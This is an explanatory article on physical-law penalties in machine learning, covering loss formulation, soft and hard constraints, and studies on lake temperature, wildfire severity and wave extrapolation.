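# Physical-law penalties in machine learning: effects on extrapolation and on physically impossible outputs

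## How a physical-law penalty works and what it can teach a model

A physical-law penalty is a term added to the error that a machine-learning model is trained to minimize. It grows as the model's output departs from a law of physics, such as conservation of mass or an equation of motion. Scientists and engineers use such penalties when measurements are scarce but part of the physics is known. They hope the model will produce fewer physically impossible outputs, such as water that appears from nowhere, and make sensible predictions in conditions that the training data do not cover.

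A model of this kind is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each training example pairs an input with a measured output, called its label. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the training loss, a single number that summarises how far the model's outputs are from the labels. A common choice is the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between output and label across the examples. This loss does not measure whether the outputs obey physical laws. Many functions can fit the same examples about equally well, and whatever makes the training procedure settle on one of them is called its inductive bias.

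Which function the model learns matters most when the inputs change. Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. The shift can be mild, as when a model trained mostly on calm days, with some storms, is used in a stormy season. Extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside the range of the training data. A model fitted to air temperatures between 0 and 30 °C has no training examples at 38 °C, and two networks that agree at 25 °C may disagree widely there. A physical law that holds at both temperatures is one of the few pieces of information available about what happens at 38 °C.

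Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* that physics can enter a model through its data, its architecture or its loss. A physical-law penalty works through the loss. The idea is older than machine learning. Since at least the 1940s, mathematicians have replaced constrained optimisation problems with unconstrained ones by adding a penalty for each violated constraint and increasing it step by step. In *Artificial Neural Networks for Solving Ordinary and Partial Differential Equations*, Lagaris, Likas and Fotiadis (1997) trained small networks to satisfy differential equations at chosen points. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, combined an equation penalty with a data error in deep networks and introduced the name physics-informed neural networks.

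### The combined loss

With penalties, training minimises a sum:

loss = E + λ₁P₁ + λ₂P₂ + …

E is the data error. Each P is a penalty term that grows as the output departs from one stated law, and each λ is a penalty weight that sets how much that law counts relative to fitting the data (some papers write α or β). If every λ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) gives a version with separate weights for equations of motion, conservation laws and boundary conditions.

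*Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2025) describes the weights as a measure of trust in the data and in the equation, but a weight also depends on the units of its penalty. If a programmer expresses a mass imbalance in grams instead of kilograms, its square grows a millionfold, and λ must shrink by the same factor to leave the training unchanged. Comparing a weight of 0.1 in one paper with a weight of 10 in another is therefore a poor way to judge which model follows its law more closely.

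### Balances, limits and equations of motion

In *Information fusion and machine learning for sensitivity analysis using physics knowledge* (2026, first published in a journal in 2021), Kapusuzoglu and Mahadevan sort physical constraints into equalities and inequalities, either of which may involve derivatives. The residual is the amount by which an output fails to satisfy an equation, so a residual of zero means the law holds exactly.

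A conservation law is an equality. Take a water tank with a known inflow I, and a model that predicts the outflow O and the change in storage S over the same hour. Water that enters must either leave or stay, so the residual is I − O − S, and the penalty is the squared imbalance:

P = (I − O − S)²

The penalty is the same for a three-litre surplus as for a three-litre deficit. Training uses the average penalty over many examples.

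An upper limit m on an output y needs a one-sided penalty, the squared excess:

P = max(0, y − m)²

The penalty is zero for any output at or below m. For a lower limit, such as the rule that a concentration cannot be negative, the two quantities inside the bracket are swapped.

For a dynamic equation, consider a cup of tea whose temperature excess T over the room falls at a rate proportional to T itself: dT/dt = −kT. A network that takes the time t as input and returns T has a derivative that software can compute exactly from its parameters. The residual at time t is dT/dt + kT, and the penalty is the mean squared residual at N chosen times:

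P = (1/N) Σ (dT/dt + kT)², summed over t₁, …, t_N

These times are collocation points, which are unlabelled inputs at which the penalty is calculated during training. They require no thermometer readings, so a modeller can add thousands of them using only more computing time.

In this literature, "boundary" can refer to either a boundary condition or a bound. A boundary condition specifies what happens at the edge of a region in space, such as the ends of a metal rod staying at 0 °C. An initial condition does the same for the start of a time interval. A bound limits an output's value wherever it occurs, such as requiring a fraction to lie between 0 and 1. Raissi and colleagues penalized violations of boundary conditions by adding squared mismatches at the edge of the region to the loss. A bound requires the one-sided formula instead.

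### When the measurement is 10 and the law gives 12

Suppose that a model has a single output y. The only measurement is 10, while a law applied to other known quantities gives 12. The combined loss is

(y − 10)² + λ(y − 12)²

Its derivative, 2(y − 10) + 2λ(y − 12), is zero at

y = (10 + 12λ)/(1 + λ)

which is a weighted average of the two numbers.

| Penalty weight λ | Output y | Distance from the law's value, 12 | Distance from the measurement, 10 |
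|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10.18 | 1.82 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 11.82 | 0.18 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 11.98 | 0.02 | 1.98 |

The distance from the law is 2/(1 + λ). It shrinks as the penalty weight λ grows but is never zero for a finite weight, so the trained output breaks the law by some amount whenever the data and the law disagree.

Whether the compromise is an improvement depends on whether the measurement or the law is wrong, and the loss takes the same values either way. If the instrument reads two units too low and the true value is 12, raising λ from 0.1 to 10 cuts the error from 1.82 to 0.18. If the true value is 10 and the law is misspecified, meaning false or incomplete for the system at hand, the same change raises the error from 0.18 to 1.82. Pulling the model away from correct data in this way is called over-regularisation. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph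 by the same Shanghai team, gives a typical cause. A system that exchanges heat or liquid with its surroundings obeys a balance that includes flows in and out, so a penalty that holds its energy or mass constant is wrong.

Random noise in the measurements changes the calculation. Let the measurement scatter around the true value with variance σ², and let the law's value be off by a fixed amount δ. The expected squared error of y is then

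(σ² + λ²δ²)/(1 + λ)²

and it is smallest at λ = σ²/δ². With σ = 2 and δ = 1 the best weight is 4. With an exact law, δ is zero and the best weight is infinite. Otchere and Shields (2026), in *Effective Dimensionality as an Operator Invariant for Physics-Preserving Constraint Adaptation*, derive the same pattern for neural networks. In their analysis the error due to noise falls steadily as λ rises, while the squared error due to a wrong law at first grows in proportion to λ² and then levels off.

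Otchere and Shields suggest trying several values of the weight λ and keeping the one that best predicts held-out measurements, rather than using their result to choose it, since the size of the law's error is usually unknown. This works for conditions like those of the held-out data, but the chosen weight may not be the best one when conditions change. A very large weight can also make the loss so hard to minimise that training fails, even when the law is right.

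### Soft and hard constraints

A physical law imposed through a penalty is a soft constraint, which the trained model may still break. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes such a law as "encouraged rather than guaranteed". Yang and colleagues point out that a penalty shifts a model's average behaviour but does not guarantee that any single output obeys the law. Small breaches can add up when a model predicts step by step, feeding each output back in as the next input. *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning* (2025) raises this objection to relying on penalties where safety is at stake. For example, a simulated fluid that loses 0.1% of its mass at each step has lost about 63% of it after a thousand steps.

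A hard constraint is built into the model's structure or its output step, so every output satisfies it. In the tank example, the model could predict only the outflow O and compute the storage change as S = I − O, so the balance would hold whatever the parameters are. Lagaris and colleagues used the same approach for initial conditions. For a solution that must equal A at x = 0, they used the form A + x·N(x), where N is the network. The second term is zero at x = 0, so the initial condition always holds. They still handled the differential equation through squared residuals, so their method combined a hard constraint on the initial condition with a soft one on the equation.

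Soft and hard constraints suit different kinds of information. *Mixed data-source transfer learning for a turbulence model augmented physics-informed neural network* (2026) treats measurements as soft constraints, because they may contain noise and outliers, and imposes certain boundary conditions as hard constraints, because a slight mismatch can produce unphysical flow. A wrong law also does more harm as a hard constraint than as a soft one. In the one-number example, the hard constraint returns 12 regardless of the instrument reading, so if the true value is 10, the error remains 2 however many good measurements are added.

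### Where training evaluates the penalty

Suppose someone has measured the cooling tea for one hour and wants to predict its temperature during the second. If all the collocation points lie in the first hour, the penalty improves the fit there, but the curve after that depends mostly on the network's inductive bias. If some of the points lie in the second hour, the equation also constrains the curve there, without any new measurements. A penalty can therefore directly constrain predictions outside the range of the training data, provided the modeller knows in advance which inputs to expect.

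The early success of physics-informed networks relied on this kind of coverage. Raissi and colleagues solved Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid in which a smooth wave steepens into a shock. They gave the network 100 known values, all at the initial time or at the spatial edges, and 10,000 collocation points spread throughout the region of space and time. The relative error was 0.067%. With the same 100 values, the error was 6.6% for 2,000 collocation points and 27% for 4,000, so accuracy did not improve steadily as points were added. The penalty applied the equation in the interior, where the network had no labels, so the experiment tested prediction beyond the labels but within the region the penalty covered.

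Performance is weaker outside the region where the penalty is applied. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues trained networks on the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how a mixture separates into phases, up to time 0.5 and measured the error between times 0.8 and 1. They then retrained only the last layer with 80 collocation points from between times 0.5 and 0.8. The relative error of a standard network fell from 0.20 to 0.17. A different activation function (the nonlinear step inside each network unit) lowered it to 0.16 without the new points and to 0.12 with them. Using points from the later interval alone worked better than mixing in points from the original one. The location of the penalty evidently matters, though in this test the choice of activation function mattered about as much. In *KD-PINN* (2025), where the collocation points clustered inside the training range, the median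 error rose continuously with distance from that range.

A denser set of points in space does not address every kind of shift in the inputs. *Interpretability and Generalization Bounds for Learning Spatial Physics* (2025) examines networks that take a whole function as input, such as the distribution of sources along a line, and return the solution of Poisson's equation for it. After training on one dataset, each network was tested on 24 others. An equation penalty did not remove the failures on unfamiliar classes of function. Even points that cover the whole line do not cover every arrangement of sources. *VERaiPHY* (2026) describes the claim that such penalties allow extrapolation as true in principle but in need of validation each time.

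### What the law leaves undetermined

A penalty can correct only errors that show up in its residual. In the tank example, with an inflow of 10, a model without a penalty might predict an outflow of 6 and a storage change of 6, an imbalance of 2. If the data error keeps both outputs as close as possible to those values, a very heavy penalty moves them to 5 and 5, which add up to the inflow. If the true values are an outflow of 8 and a storage change of 2, the storage error falls from 4 to 3, but the outflow error rises from 2 to 3. One equation cannot determine two unknown outputs, so the penalty changes their sum but not their difference, and most of the error here was in the difference.

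A limit constrains the output much less. Once an output is inside the permitted range, the squared excess and its derivative are both zero, so the penalty no longer affects where in the range it falls.

Differential equations have free directions too. The steady temperature u along a uniform rod satisfies d²u/dx² = 0, and every straight line a + bx solves that equation, so a and b must come from measurements or boundary conditions. Otchere and Shields measured how many directions such equations leave free in trained networks. They found 3.00 for a third-order equation and 1.10 for a first-order equation, where theory gives 1. For a second-order equation they found 2.00, whether the network had 150 parameters or more than 30,000, so a larger network does not remove this freedom. Some equations, such as Poisson's equation on a two-dimensional region without boundary conditions, leave infinitely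 many directions free. After a shift, the missing constants must be right for the new conditions, and the equation alone does not supply them.

### Whether the law still holds after the shift

The usual method assumes that the governing equation is known exactly. *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification* (2026) notes that this assumption often fails in complex systems, where equations omit unresolved effects or unknown interactions. Conservation of mass still holds when conditions change, but a particular mass balance can become incomplete if water starts to leave by a route that the formula omits. Coefficients are even more likely to be wrong under new conditions. The constant k for the cup of tea depends on the surrounding air, so a value fitted in a still room is too low for a windy garden.

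A misspecified law does the most harm in the region of shift, where a penalty is supposed to be most useful, because there are usually no labels there to counteract it. In the one-number example, removing the measurement leaves only λ(y − 12)², which is minimized at y = 12 for every positive λ. A network shares its parameters between regions, so labels elsewhere still have some influence, but a small λ offers much less protection outside the data than inside them. The correction paper proposes learning the discrepancy between the approximate law and the real system from observations. This helps where observations exist, but elsewhere the learned correction must also extrapolate. A true law can also make a bad penalty, for instance when it holds for the average of many possible outcomes and training imposes it on each one.

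### Accuracy and violation rate

The violation rate is the share of outputs that break a stated law by more than a set tolerance. Two sets of outputs can have the same average penalty but different violation rates. If one of 100 outputs has an imbalance of 10 and the rest have none, the mean squared imbalance is 1, the same as if all 100 had an imbalance of 1. With a tolerance of 0.5, the violation rate is 1% in the first case and 100% in the second. A violation rate means little without its tolerance, and a rate measured in the training range may not hold for shifted inputs.

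Accuracy needs to be reported separately from the violation rate because neither determines the other. The tank model that predicted 5 and 5 had a violation rate of zero but was wrong by 3 on both outputs. Predictions of 8.1 and 2.1 would have been much more accurate, but their imbalance of 0.2 would have exceeded a tolerance of 0.1.

In *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, McShannon and Dietrich (2026) trained networks on the flow in a box whose lid slides sideways, first with the correct Reynolds number (the ratio of inertial to viscous effects) of 400 and then with values that were wrong by 5 to 100%. The flows from the wrong values differed from the correctly specified ones by 26 to 71%, but the training losses were 0.0071 to 0.0089, against 0.0088 with the right number, so a low loss did not show that the coefficient was correct. Part of the difference between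 the flows may reflect incomplete training, since in their tests on Burgers' equation, networks trained with the same correct equation also diverged from one random start to another. McShannon and Dietrich could recover the coefficient by finding the value that best fits the trained network's own derivatives. Networks trained at a Reynolds number of 150 but documented as 100 yielded estimates of 149 to 152. This check can reveal a mismatch with the documentation, but only measurements of the real flow can establish whether the documented value was right.

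## Lake temperature and wildfire severity: constraints on the direction of an effect

Some physical knowledge gives only the direction in which one quantity changes with another. Water in a lake does not become less dense with depth, and stronger wind should not make a wildfire less severe. Such a rule can still exclude some of the impossible answers that a network would otherwise produce.

Researchers have tested such rules on lakes and wildfires by training models on the same data with and without the rules. Most of the lake models use penalties, while the wildfire models use hard constraints. The analysis accompanying the wildfire models also gives an upper bound on how much certain penalties can reduce accuracy.

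### The density penalty

Water temperature affects fish growth and harmful algal blooms, and lake scientists need estimates of it for depths and days without measurements. In *Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)*, Karpatne, Watkins and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict water temperature from depth, date and weather. Their physical rule is that water density must never decrease with depth, because denser water sinks.

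Temperature follows no such simple rule, because fresh water is densest at about 4 °C. The bottom of a lake is usually colder than the surface in summer, but it can be warmer in winter. The penalty therefore needs a conversion from predicted temperature T, in °C, to density ρ, in kilograms per cubic metre:

ρ = 1000 × [1 − (T + 288.9414)(T − 3.9863)² / (508929.2 × (T + 68.12963))]

For each pair of neighbouring depths on each day, the penalty counts any excess of the upper density over the lower one:

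P = average of max(0, ρ_upper − ρ_lower)

Suppose a network predicts 10 °C at one depth and 11 °C half a metre below it. The densities are 999.73 and 999.63, so this pair contributes about 0.09. If the two temperatures were swapped, the pair would contribute nothing.

Because this penalty is not squared, its effect on the output does not weaken as the density inversion shrinks, and a finite weight can remove an inversion completely. In the earlier example, where the measurement is 10 and the law's value is 12, replacing λ(y − 12)² with λ|y − 12| gives y = 10 + λ/2 up to λ = 4 and exactly 12 for any larger weight.

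The formula contains only predicted temperatures, so it needs no labels. Karpatne and colleagues evaluated it at every half metre of depth for every day from April 1980 to January 2016. For Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, this gave 662,781 unlabelled inputs, compared with 3,000 labelled measurements for training. They tested accuracy on a block of years with training years on both sides. The unlabelled grid included the test years, and they used the same grid to count inversions. Their results therefore come from years that had no training labels but to which the penalty was applied during training, much as collocation points filled the region without labels in the Burgers' equation test.

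On Lake Mille Lacs in Minnesota, an ordinary network had a root-mean-square error of 1.18 °C, and its predicted profiles contained a density inversion on about 73% of days. A second network also received temperatures simulated by the General Lake Model, which calculates heating, evaporation and mixing from physical equations. Its error was lower, but inversions still appeared on about 72% of days. Adding the density penalty reduced the error to 0.73 °C and nearly eliminated the inversions.

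Adding the simulated input reduced the network's error on Lake Mendota from 2.07 to 1.93 °C, and adding the penalty reduced it by another 0.14 °C, to 1.79 °C. With only 800 training measurements from Mille Lacs, the networks with and without the penalty had similar errors, but the penalty still prevented physically impossible profiles by keeping the densities in the correct order.

### Recurrent networks on Lake Mendota

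Jia, Karpatne and colleagues (2018), in *Physics Guided Recurrent Neural Networks for Modeling Dynamical Systems*, extended the method to recurrent networks, which carry information from one day to the next. They trained the networks on two-thirds of 13,543 measurements from Lake Mendota and tested them on the rest. They measured inconsistency as the average number of density violations per date and depth.

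| Model | Simulated temperatures | Density penalty | Error (°C) | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process model | – | – | 2.6544 | 0.0051 |
| Ordinary network | No | No | 1.8830 | 0.1920 |
| Recurrent network | No | No | 1.6042 | 0.2024 |
| Physics-guided network without its penalty | Yes | No | 1.6068 | 0.1798 |
| Physics-guided network | Yes | Yes | 1.4791 | 0.0732 |

The full physics-guided network adds two things to the recurrent network, simulated temperatures and a density penalty. Testing a version without the penalty separates their effects. Adding the simulated temperatures made almost no difference to the error and lowered the inconsistency slightly. Adding the density penalty then cut the error by 8% and the inconsistency by 59%. About 7 in every 100 checks still failed, which is possible because the penalty is a soft constraint.

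The process model has the fewest density violations in the table but the largest temperature error. Its equations keep lighter water above denser water, but they can predict temperatures that are several degrees too high or too low at every depth. The recurrent network has a moderate error and violates the density ordering in about one check in five.

These inconsistency figures are not comparable with those for Mille Lacs. Karpatne and colleagues counted a day as inconsistent if its profile broke the rule anywhere, whereas the recurrent study also averaged over depths. A profile with one inversion among 40 pairs of depths would score 1 by the first method and 0.025 by the second.

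### The energy balance and simulated data

A lake warms when it gains more heat than it loses. Jia, Willard and colleagues (2018), in *Physics Guided RNNs for Modeling Dynamical Systems*, turned this balance into a second penalty. They calculated the lake's stored heat U from the predicted temperatures at all depths, and the net heat flux F from the weather and the predicted surface temperature. The penalty for each ice-free day is

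max(0, |ΔU − F| − τ)

where ΔU is the change in stored heat until the next day and τ is a tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because the balance leaves out some smaller flows of heat, including exchange with the sediment and with incoming streams. They set it to the largest daily imbalance in the process model.

The study is useful here because it varied the energy penalty separately from pretraining, although energy conservation, unlike the density rule, does not prescribe a direction. In pretraining, the network learns to imitate the process model's simulated temperatures before it trains on real measurements. The simulations used default settings not fitted to the lake, and their error was 2.95 °C. The table gives the network's error in °C after training on three different shares of the 8,037 training measurements.

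| Training method | 2% of measurements | 20% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 2.311 | 1.531 | 1.489 |
| With energy penalty | 2.156 | 1.484 | 1.466 |
| With pretraining | 1.650 | 1.417 | 1.385 |
| With both | 1.592 | 1.409 | 1.377 |

Most of the benefit came from pretraining on simulated data. With 2% of the measurements, about 160, the penalty alone reduced the error by 0.16 °C and pretraining alone reduced it by 0.66 °C. After pretraining, the penalty reduced it by only another 0.06 °C. With all the data, the penalty contributed about 0.01 to 0.02 °C, well within the spread of 0.06 to 0.09 °C between repeated runs.

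The energy penalty left many density inversions. When Jia and colleagues added the density penalty, violations fell to 0.21% of neighbouring pairs. The energy penalty cannot replace the density penalty because a model can balance the lake's total heat and still predict denser water above lighter water.

Jia, Willard and colleagues (2020), in *Physics-Guided Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery*, extended the test to only 16 training measurements. The recurrent network's error was 4.615 °C. Adding the energy penalty lowered it to 4.107 °C, still much worse than the 2.616 °C of a process model calibrated with the same share of the data. Combining the penalty with pretraining lowered the error to 2.056 °C. Such scarcity is typical, as fewer than 1% of the lakes studied by the US Geological Survey had 100 or more days of temperature observations.

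### Tests on other years, seasons and climates

Both energy-penalty studies tested their models on November 1991 to May 2003 and trained them on the years before and after. Training used no measurements from the test period, but the test years fell between training years at the same lake, so the distribution shift was mild. The studies did not test whether a conservation law still helps in a warmer climate. In the 2020 study, Jia and colleagues also applied the energy penalty to the entire study period, so training could use the weather of the test years.

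Training included every season, so the seasonal results show where the model was weak but do not test it on an unseen season. The network with pretraining and the energy penalty clearly beat the calibrated process model in summer and autumn, roughly matched it in spring and did worse in winter. The energy penalty did not apply when the lake had ice cover, because ice and snow change how the lake reflects and loses heat. This may have contributed to the winter result, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

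In a harder test from their 2018 study, Jia and colleagues pretrained networks on simulations of a lake in Florida's climate and applied them to Lake Mendota without any local measurements. The energy penalty reduced the error by only 4%, from 9.010 to 8.657 °C, although energy is conserved in both climates. Further training on 2% of the Mendota measurements reduced the error far more, to 1.930 °C without the penalty and 1.759 °C with it.

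*Process-guided deep learning predictions of lake water temperature* (2019) supports the same conclusion. Its model combined an energy penalty with pretraining, and the tests included predictions outside the range of the training data. On two closely studied lakes, it outperformed both an ordinary deep-learning model and a process model, but only when the pretraining data varied more than the training period did. Across 68 lakes, its median error was 1.65 °C, compared with 1.78 °C for the deep-learning model and 2.03 °C for the process model, though one of the simpler models was more accurate in a few lakes. These medians do not separate the effect of the penalty from that of pretraining, but the result from the two lakes suggests that simulated examples of unusual conditions were essential.

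### When small changes to the network undo the penalty

Scientists often want a range of plausible temperatures as well as a single prediction. Monte Carlo dropout is one method for estimating that range. It runs a trained network many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and uses the spread of the predictions as an estimate of uncertainty.

Daw, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Physics-Guided Architecture (PGA) of Neural Networks for Quantifying Uncertainty*, found that the density penalty no longer kept predictions physically consistent under this procedure. They trained on the first four years of records from two lakes and tested on later years, using 40% of the training data and 100 random versions of each network. They counted a violation when density fell by more than 0.00001 kg/m³ from one depth to the next.

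On Lake Mendota, the violation rate was 32% without a penalty and 34% with one. At Falling Creek Reservoir in Virginia, it was 28% without and 27% with. Averaging the 100 predictions cancelled some of the inversions, but on Mendota the averaged profiles still had violation rates of 10% without the penalty and 12% with it. Daw and colleagues attribute the penalty's failure to the random changes, since training with a penalty adjusts one particular set of parameters and doesn't guarantee that nearby sets will avoid violations.

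The alternative was a hard constraint. The network works down from the surface, calculating each layer's density by adding a non-negative increment to the density of the layer above, so density never decreases with depth, whatever the network's parameters. Two temperatures can correspond to the same density, one on each side of 4 °C, so a second part of the network learns to convert density back into temperature. The guarantee covers the internal density but not this learned conversion, and 1% of the Mendota checks still failed. At Falling Creek, the failure rate rounded to zero.

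The hard constraint improved accuracy at Falling Creek but not at Mendota. At Falling Creek, the error of the averaged prediction was 1.88 °C with the hard constraint, 2.12 °C with the penalty and 2.27 °C with neither. At Mendota, the errors were 1.63, 1.62 and 1.63 °C, respectively. The hard constraint's clearest benefit was that it made nearly every individual prediction physically possible.

*Adaptive Process-Guided Learning* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) later extended physical guidance from lake temperature to dissolved oxygen, combining physical models with recurrent networks. The aim is again to make predictions both accurate and physically consistent.

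### Wildfire severity and the value of an ignored input

If a constraint makes a model less accurate, the cause may be a wrong rule, difficult training or the choice of test data. In *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, Kriuk (2026) derives a limit on the drop in accuracy for rules about the direction of an effect, then measures it on 26,681 fire records from Eurasia.

Kriuk assigned each fire to one of three ordered classes: controlled burn, uncontrolled burn or wildfire. The model uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Textbook rules require that predicted severity not fall as temperature or wind rises, and not rise with humidity or precipitation. Kriuk imposed these rules as hard constraints on how the trees split the data, so there is no penalty weight to tune.

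The limit comes from comparing the constrained model with an ablated one, meaning a model from which the constrained inputs have been removed. The proof takes three steps:

1. A model that ignores an input gives the same output whatever the input's value, so it never moves in the forbidden direction.
2. Every model that ignores the constrained inputs is therefore among the models that the constraint permits.
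3. The best permitted model must be at least as good as the best model in this smaller group.

If E* is the lowest error that any model in a group can reach, then

E*(all models) ≤ E*(constrained models) ≤ E*(models ignoring the inputs)

The cost of the constraint is the first gap, between all models and constrained ones. The ablation gap is the distance from the first quantity to the last, which is how much the inputs are worth when the model has everything else. Subtracting E*(all models) throughout gives

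0 ≤ cost ≤ ablation gap

The error added by the constraint can be as large as the ablation gap. If an outcome always falls when an input rises, but the constraint requires it to rise, the best permitted model may do no better than a constant, and the input then adds nothing to its accuracy. An increase in error close to the ablation gap is therefore evidence against the rule. If the ablation gap is itself close to zero, even a false rule adds little error.

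### How coordinates hide the cost

Kriuk scored the models by macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, where higher is better. For each class, the F1 score combines the share of predicted cases that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over the classes. Since 89% of the records are wildfires, a model that always predicts "wildfire" is right most of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.3132.

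The table compares models with and without latitude and longitude. A random split places neighbouring fires in both the training and test data, while a spatial split holds out whole blocks, with sizes given in degrees. All the constraints here use directions estimated from the training data. These often matched the textbook directions and differed mainly on precipitation.

| Split | Coordinates | Unconstrained | Constrained | Weather inputs removed | Cost | Ablation gap |
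|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 0.8316 | 0.7843 | 0.7028 | 0.0473 | 0.1288 |
| Random | No | 0.7358 | 0.3888 | 0.3132 | 0.3470 | 0.4226 |
| 1° blocks | Yes | 0.6534 | 0.6078 | 0.5592 | 0.0456 | 0.0942 |
| 2° blocks | Yes | 0.6029 | 0.5850 | 0.5602 | 0.0179 | 0.0427 |
| 2° blocks | No | 0.5030 | 0.3713 | 0.3132 | 0.1317 | 0.1898 |
| 5° blocks | Yes | 0.5854 | 0.5625 | 0.5670 | 0.0229 | 0.0184 |
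| 10° blocks | Yes | 0.5218 | 0.5357 | 0.5168 | −0.0139 | 0.0050 |

Under the random split, the same kind of constraint lowers the score by 0.0473 with coordinates and by 0.3470 without them, about seven times as much. A model given only coordinates scores 0.7028, so location can largely replace the weather information that the constraint makes unusable. Without coordinates, the constrained model scores 0.3888, only slightly above the score for always answering "wildfire". The constraint removes 82% of the gain over that baseline that the weather inputs had provided.

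Kriuk interprets a ratio this high as a sign that the rules fit the data poorly. The target may be part of the reason, because it mixes severity with the type of fire. Controlled burns are at the bottom of the scale, but people choose when to light them, so this ranking may not follow the weather the way a physical measure of intensity would.

The spatial splits are closer to a test of distribution shift, since the model must predict for areas it was not trained on. With coordinates, the unconstrained score falls from 0.8316 under the random split to 0.6029 with 2° blocks. The constraint lowers the score by 0.0473 under the random split and by 0.0179 with 2° blocks. A smaller drop was almost inevitable, because weather adds much less to what coordinates provide with 2° blocks, which shrinks the ablation gap to a third of its size under the random split. The smaller drop is therefore weak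 evidence that physical rules become more useful in new places.

At 10° the constrained model scores 0.0139 higher than the unconstrained one, which is weak evidence that the constraint helps with transfer. Kriuk estimated the experiment's resolution by checking 318 pairs of models whose order the theory fixes. Eighteen pairs came out in the wrong order, the worst by 0.0220, so differences smaller than that are not very reliable. At 2° with coordinates, the constraint lowers the score, but also by less than 0.0220. All runs used a single random seed, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

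This suggests a quick check before training a constrained model. The check compares a model fitted with all the inputs to one fitted without the inputs that the constraint would affect. If their scores differ by less than the experiment can resolve, the data cannot show how much the constraint reduces accuracy.

### Frequent violations at a low cost

Kriuk tested whether an unconstrained model that often breaks a rule loses much of its accuracy when the rule is enforced. To find violations, Kriuk moved each weather input up and down by 5% of its interquartile range (the width of the middle half of its values) and counted how often the predicted severity changed in the wrong direction, ignoring negligible changes.

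Under the random split, the unconstrained model with coordinates broke the textbook rules in 48% of these checks, close to chance. Enforcing the rules worsened performance by 0.0501. Although the weather-only model had almost the same violation rate, also 48%, enforcing the rules there worsened performance by 0.3516, about seven times as much.

A model can have a high violation rate without losing accuracy. In a simple example, the correct class depends only on input B, and the model also responds to input A, but too weakly to change any classification. If this response runs in the forbidden direction, the violation rate can be close to 100%, yet removing the response would change no classifications. Conversely, a model may obey one rule perfectly, while enforcing the opposite rule would ruin its predictions.

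Enforcing a rule can therefore reduce accuracy only slightly even when an unconstrained model often violates it.

### Which penalties the limit covers

Kriuk's limit extends to soft constraints if the penalty is zero for every model that ignores the constrained inputs. Let f be the model that minimises E + λP, and let g be the most accurate model that ignores those inputs. Since P(g) = 0,

E(f) ≤ E(f) + λP(f) ≤ E(g)

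The right-hand side no longer contains the weight λ, so the ideal penalised model is at least as accurate as the model without the inputs, however large λ is.

The lake density penalty meets this condition. A model that ignores depth and every input that varies with it predicts one temperature for the whole water column, so the predicted density is constant and the penalty is zero. The limit is loose here, however. Lake Mendota's average summer temperature is 20.9 °C at the surface and 10.5 °C at 24 metres, so a model without depth would be very inaccurate, and the penalty could reduce accuracy considerably before reaching the limit.

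Conservation laws generally fail the condition. A lake model that ignores the weather predicts the same change in stored heat for a sunny day as for a cloudy one, but the energy balance requires different changes, so the model's penalty is positive. Equation residuals usually fail too. For the cooling cup of tea, a model that ignores time predicts a constant temperature excess c, which leaves a residual of kc in the equation dT/dt = −kT. The residual is zero only if the model predicts that the tea is at room temperature. A heavy penalty of either kind can therefore make a model worse than one without the inputs.

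Even for the penalties it covers, the theorem compares the best possible models in each group. A real training run uses limited data, may stop at a poor solution and often minimises a different quantity from the one in the final test. In the 5° row of the wildfire table, for example, the constrained model scored 0.5625, slightly below the 0.5670 of the model without weather inputs. This does not contradict the theorem, because the trained models were not the ideal ones it describes.

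The limit also does not protect a model when conditions change after training. A rule that water becomes colder with depth would usually do little harm on summer data, because it is usually true then. In winter, however, Lake Mendota averages 4.8 °C at the surface and 5.7 °C at 24 metres, so a model trained on summer measurements under this rule would predict the winter profile upside down.

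## Wave motion: predicting beyond the labelled region

An equation of motion contains much more information than a rule about direction, because it links a system's state at one moment to its state at the next. A modeller might therefore label only the early part of a motion and hope that the equation is enough for the network to predict what follows. Waves are a demanding test of this approach because sound in a closed box with perfectly reflecting walls never dies away, so a network cannot succeed at later times by predicting that the air is at rest.

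In *Using physics-informed regularization to improve extrapolation capabilities of neural networks*, a 2021 workshop paper, Davini, Thomas and colleagues trained networks to predict the pressure p and velocity v of simulated sound in a square box from position and time. The box has sides of length 1 and the wave speed is 1, so a wave crosses it in one unit of time. All labels came from times 0 to 1, and the extrapolation test covered times 1 to 2. The training set included a random 1% of the simulation's interior points and 10% of its boundary points at every hundredth of a time unit.

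With density and stiffness both set to 1, the equations are

∂p/∂t + ∇·v = 0 and ∂v/∂t + ∇p = 0

The first equation makes pressure rise where air flows together, and the second makes air accelerate from high pressure towards low. Davini and colleagues tried three penalties:

- The first-order penalty adds the sizes of the residuals of these two equations.
- The second-order penalty uses the residual of ∂²p/∂t² = ∇²p, which follows from combining them.
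- The boundary penalty is the size of the velocity perpendicular to the wall, which should be zero because air cannot pass through.

The penalty weights were zero for the first 400 of 2,500 passes through the data, so the network learned to fit the labels before the equations influenced it. The weights then rose steadily to 0.055 by pass 2,250 and stayed there. The table gives average errors over five runs.

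| Penalties | Error, times 0 to 1 | Error, times 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0018 | 0.18 |
| First-order and boundary | 0.0073 | 0.031 |
| Second-order | 0.018 | 0.19 |

The first-order and boundary penalties together cut the extrapolation error almost sixfold but quadrupled the error at labelled times. The second-order penalty increased the early error tenfold without improving later predictions.

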